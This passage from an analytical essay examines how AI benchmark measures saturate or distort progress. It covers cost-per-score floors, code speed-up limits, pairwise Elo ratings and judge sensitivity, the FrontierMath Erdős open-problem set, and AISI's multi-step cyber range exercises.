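Ceilings can distort this estimate more than the AlexNet one. Hernandez and Brown compared the computing power that actual networks needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Ho and colleagues inferred the saving from how fast the index rises at the frontier, where saturated benchmarks and faulty items distort scores most. Suppose hidden ceilings made the measured rise of 0.55 units a year too low by 0.05. Correcting that would increase the rise in b to 0.347 and the yearly factor from 6 to almost 8. If overestimating the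 difficulty of new benchmarks had instead made the measured rise too high by 0.05, the true factor would be a little over 4. A 9% error in the index's pace changes the result by a quarter or more.

### Falling costs during a plateau

The fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score shows how quickly other systems catch up with an earlier result. This cost can keep falling even if the best models stop improving, as it did in the year after GPT-4.

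While GPT-4 held the ECI record, from March 2023 to February 2024, the price of matching its score on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 to $6.00 per million tokens in Epoch AI's data. A week later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku lowered it to $0.50. An analyst who tracked only this price would have correctly reported fast progress, but would have missed that the capability frontier hardly moved.

Gundlach and colleagues found, however, that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. As they point out, this can happen even while the price of computation falls. If that price falls 10-fold but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much computation, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

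Some of the rise in top scores came from larger budgets. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. The gap was proportionally smaller on OTIS Mock AIME, where scores rose by 2.6 logits a year, or 2.2 at constant cost. Anyone judging whether the frontier is slowing down needs to know what the record scores cost, because a steady rise may depend on spending that cannot grow at the same rate forever.

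For language models in general, as on ARC-AGI-1, how fast costs fall depends on the score chosen. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. One reason they suggest is that developers of stronger models made more use of distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Another reason is that the first system to reach a high score is usually less efficient than those that reach it later, so costs measured from that point have more room to fall.

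### Lower costs without better models

Developers can reduce the cost of a given score without making their models more useful, for example by training on the test or very similar material. Epoch AI says that using knowledge of a benchmark to guide training seems to have become more common since 2024. A model that has practised a type of puzzle needs fewer attempts and less reasoning, so its cost falls along with its error rate. This could bias the ARC-AGI-1 trend in either direction, because OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles.

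Purpose-built systems raise the same doubt. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 75% on the same benchmark with GPT-5.2 by changing the prompt and the code around the model, and called the gains in accuracy and cost remarkable. The Decoder reports an objection that the approach is specific to ARC-AGI and may not transfer to other work.

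A system can also reach a high score cheaply by learning from a stronger one. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small model, scored 96.4, just above the human baseline of 95.4, after reading game manuals written by an agent using GPT-5.6. Bedi was promoting his own company's software, and the result covers only the public games, but it shows that the cost per task can leave out work a larger model has already done. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data for a similar reason, because the computing power behind such a model includes some that went into its teacher.

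Prices can also fall because sellers accept less profit, or a loss. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a price of zero, which they took to be promotional offers. On OTIS Mock AIME, the yearly fall was 11.7-fold for all models but 4.7-fold for open-weight models, and competition may account for much of the difference. Epoch AI looked for clear evidence that shrinking margins had lowered prices and found none. Google's discount on Gemini 3.8 Flash runs only until the end of 2026, and if the price then rises, the same model will cost more for the same score. Under the strict definition, cost(t) would not rise, because it is the lowest price ever recorded, even if that price is no longer available.

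### A floor in cost

The price of reaching a fixed score can approach a floor, much as scores approach a benchmark's ceiling. Epoch AI's longest series tracks the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU. That price fell 10-fold in the six months to March 2023, from $20 to $2 per million tokens, but only 1.9-fold between April and October 2024, from $0.13 to $0.07. No cheaper model had appeared by the time the data ended in early 2025. The decline slowed because developers had little reason to sell tokens for much less than seven cents a million and still had to pay for hardware and electricity however small the model was, not because they had become worse at making small models.

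The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles will reach a similar limit. If a model needs at least 5,000 tokens to read a puzzle and write the answer, and the cheapest tokens stay at $0.07 per million, a puzzle can't cost less than $0.00035. That is about 1,500 times less than Gemini 3.1 Pro's $0.52. If the cost kept falling 29-fold a year, the cheapest system would reach that limit in a little over two years. The curve would flatten before then, and an analyst could mistake the flattening for a slowdown in AI.

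Moving to a higher score postpones the problem, because the first systems to reach a high score cost far more than the minimum. But the analyst then has to start a new series, and its first price, like the o3 preview's, may be little more than a guess.

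## Measures with no top score

Even the cost of reaching a fixed score eventually approaches a minimum. Researchers sometimes try to avoid such limits by using measures with no maximum, such as how many times faster a model can make a program run, or ratings based on how often people prefer its answers. These measures can still flatten while models improve, because something other than the scale limits each one.

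### Speed-up tasks

Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

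In another experiment in the same article, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the work between a floor (the weak supervisor's own performance) and a ceiling (the strong model's performance after training on correct answers). Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. Better agents could barely improve on that score, while on the speed-up task they could still reach 100 or 200 times.

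Hardware still limits the speed-up, because a chip can do only so many calculations per second. Suppose the starting code takes 1,000 seconds, and the chip needs at least 10 seconds to do the necessary calculations. No rewrite that does those calculations can then be more than 100 times as fast. A model that makes the code 52 times as fast has cut the running time to 19.2 seconds, of which 9.2 are avoidable. The table shows what happens if each later model halves the avoidable time.

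| Avoidable time | Running time | Speed-up | Gain on the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds | 52 times | |
| 4.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds | 68 times | 31% |
| 2.3 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 81 times | 19% |
| 1.2 seconds | 11.2 seconds | 90 times | 10% |

For a model with a speed-up of 3 times, halving the avoidable time would have raised the speed-up by 94%. The same improvement produces a smaller measured gain as the running time nears 10 seconds.

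The real limit on the speed-up is unknown. The speed-up doubled about four times in the eleven months from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview. If the limit were 100 times, less than one doubling would be left, and at that pace the measure would flatten within about three months even if the models kept improving. The limit is hard to estimate because a cleverer method may pass the checks with fewer calculations, which would raise the limit.

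Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. If the starting code had wasted twice as much time in ways that every model fixes, the two results would have been about 6 times and 104 times. The ratio between them would still be about 17, so Anthropic considers comparisons on the same task more informative than the multiple. The hardware limit still distorts the ratio, though, because it holds back only the stronger model.

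### Pairwise ratings and the judge

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess. If model A is rated G points above model B, the scale predicts that A wins a share w of their comparisons:

w = 1/(1 + 10^(−G/400))

Solving for the gap gives

G = 400 · log₁₀(w/(1 − w))

The gap between two models' Elo ratings is the logit of the rate at which one beats the other, multiplied by about 174. A win rate of 50% means no gap, 64% means a gap of 100 points, and 91% means about 400. The scale has no top, because a new model can always beat the current leader. If each new model wins 64% of its comparisons with the one before, the top rating rises by 100 points per model indefinitely.

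The formula works only if the judge can tell which answer is better. Suppose the newer of two models gives the better answer 90% of the time. If the judge notices the difference in a share d of comparisons and picks at random in the rest, the newer model's win rate is 0.5 + 0.4d.

| Differences the judge notices | Win rate of the newer model | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 382 points |
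| Half | 70% | 147 points |
| One in five | 58% | 56 points |
| One in twenty | 52% | 14 points |

The models differ by the same amount in every row. If the judge notices fewer differences with each generation, the win rate approaches 50% and the ratings at the top bunch together, as scores do near a benchmark's ceiling. Small gaps also take many more votes to detect. About 25 votes are enough to distinguish a 70% win rate from 50%, while a 52% win rate takes about 2,500.

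A judge may miss a difference between two models' answers because the question was so easy that both answers are good, or because the difference is beyond the judge's knowledge. Harder questions would fix the first problem but make the second worse. One way to check for the second problem is to have specialists judge a sample of the same pairs. If they prefer the newer model 70% of the time and ordinary voters prefer it 52% of the time, the voters missed differences that the specialists could see. If the specialists also prefer it 52% of the time, either the questions are too easy or the models are alike.

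Ratings can also rise without any gain in capability, because models trained to write in a style voters like will win more comparisons.

Anthropic used pairwise comparisons at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session turned out then chose between the model's next step and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On the LMArena scale, those win rates put the models 7 and 100 points above the researchers.

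The researchers were unusually weak opponents here because Anthropic had picked moments when they went wrong. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which corresponds to a rating 240 points below the researchers'. Knowing the outcome helps the judge see differences that a voter would miss, but the measure still has a limit. Anthropic's chart marks a "practical ceiling", the win rate of an ideal answer written with the whole session in view. The judge is also a Claude model, so it may share the models' blind spots.

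### Problems that nobody has solved

Mathematicians already knew the answers to the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, which models nearly exhausted in 14 months. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that were still open in August 2026. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues online. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems, requiring that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

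In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The test therefore could not separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5, although they had been 13 points apart on Tier 4.

Astra solved its two problems on every attempt, six for one and four for the other, so the solutions were not luck. With larger budgets and more attempts, it solved only three more problems. Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all their attempts with Astra, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems produced no solutions. Most of the set is evidently far beyond Astra, so a successor could be considerably better without scoring much higher.

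Two features of the test keep models at this floor for longer. A model earns nothing for a partial result, even one that mathematicians would value highly, such as a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem. It must also write the whole proof in Lean, including any known results the proof relies on that Lean's library lacks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof that ran to 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could therefore be able to solve a problem well before it could score on it.

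Progress may also come in jumps. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom think one insight is unlikely to settle all seven, but if one did, the score would rise by 10 points at once.

The set can also run out of unsolved problems without any model scoring well on it, because each problem can be solved for the first time only once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 problems that had been solved by 29 October 2026, less than three months after Bloom chose them. Many were solved at once, when OpenAI published several hundred proofs from an unreleased model. Later models may have those proofs in their training data, so Epoch AI suggests dropping the solved problems and comparing all models on the rest.

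Dropping them would leave 51 problems, none of which Astra has solved in any attempt, so its score would fall from 3% to zero. Suppose a model arrives in 2027 that could solve all 17 dropped problems without help, plus one other. Its unaided score would be 26% on the original set but only 2% on the reduced one. A chart of reduced scores would show almost no progress since Astra, because the filter removes the problems that have turned out to be solvable. Keeping the 17 problems could instead overstate progress, because models might get credit for proofs they have memorised.

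The set may also have a hidden ceiling. Some of the conjectures could be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, and auditors can't find them the way they find a wrong answer key, because nobody knows the answers. The risk is smaller than in Epoch AI's other collection of open problems, because a disproof counts in the Erdős set, so a false conjecture is still solvable. In the other collection, a solution has to be an object that a program can check, and Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no such solution.

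A count of all the open problems AI has solved, unlike a score on a fixed set, has no ceiling, because mathematicians keep posing new ones. But the count depends on how many problems people give to the models. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from roughly 4,000 problems tried, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). If OpenAI had tried 8,000 similar problems with the same model, it would probably have solved about twice as many. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that companies usually announce their successes but not their failures, so readers generally can't tell what share of attempts succeeded.

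### Partial credit on long chains

A test can also give credit for each step of a long task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a 32-step exercise on a simulated network and reports both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of attempts that reach the end.

Step counts register progress earlier than completions do. If every step is equally hard, a model has a chance p of passing each one, and an attempt ends at the first failure, then on a chain of n steps

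average steps completed = p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p)

chance of completing the chain = pⁿ

For 32 steps, halving the error rate repeatedly gives these results:

| Chance of error per step | Average steps completed | Chance of full completion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |
| 0.63% | 28.9 | 82% |

The first halving more than doubles the step count, but it leaves the model with only a 3% chance of completing the chain, so the model would most likely fail all of ten attempts. Near the end of the chain, the step count is less sensitive than the completion rate. The last halving adds fewer than 3 steps but raises the completion rate by 15 percentage points.

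In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts, so counting only completions would have given every earlier model a zero. Under the table's assumptions, going from 16 steps to 22 means the error rate per step halved.

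Real steps vary in difficulty, which can create a plateau in the middle of the scale. If step 17 were much harder than the others, successive models would all stop at about step 16 even as they improved.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. A completion rate of 60% corresponds to about 25 steps in the simplified model, so the step count had little room left to rise.

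AISI had warned in April that exercises like this one would stop distinguishing between the best models, and it built harder ones. The hardest took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in the test, so the counts may somewhat overstate the models' abilities.

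The completion count therefore went from its minimum to its maximum from one model to the next. A model with a true success rate of 80% would pass 12 attempts out of 12 about 7% of the time, so the results are only weak evidence against that rate for either Astra model. They also don't establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor. To find out, AISI would need a longer exercise or a measure such as the cost of a successful attempt.
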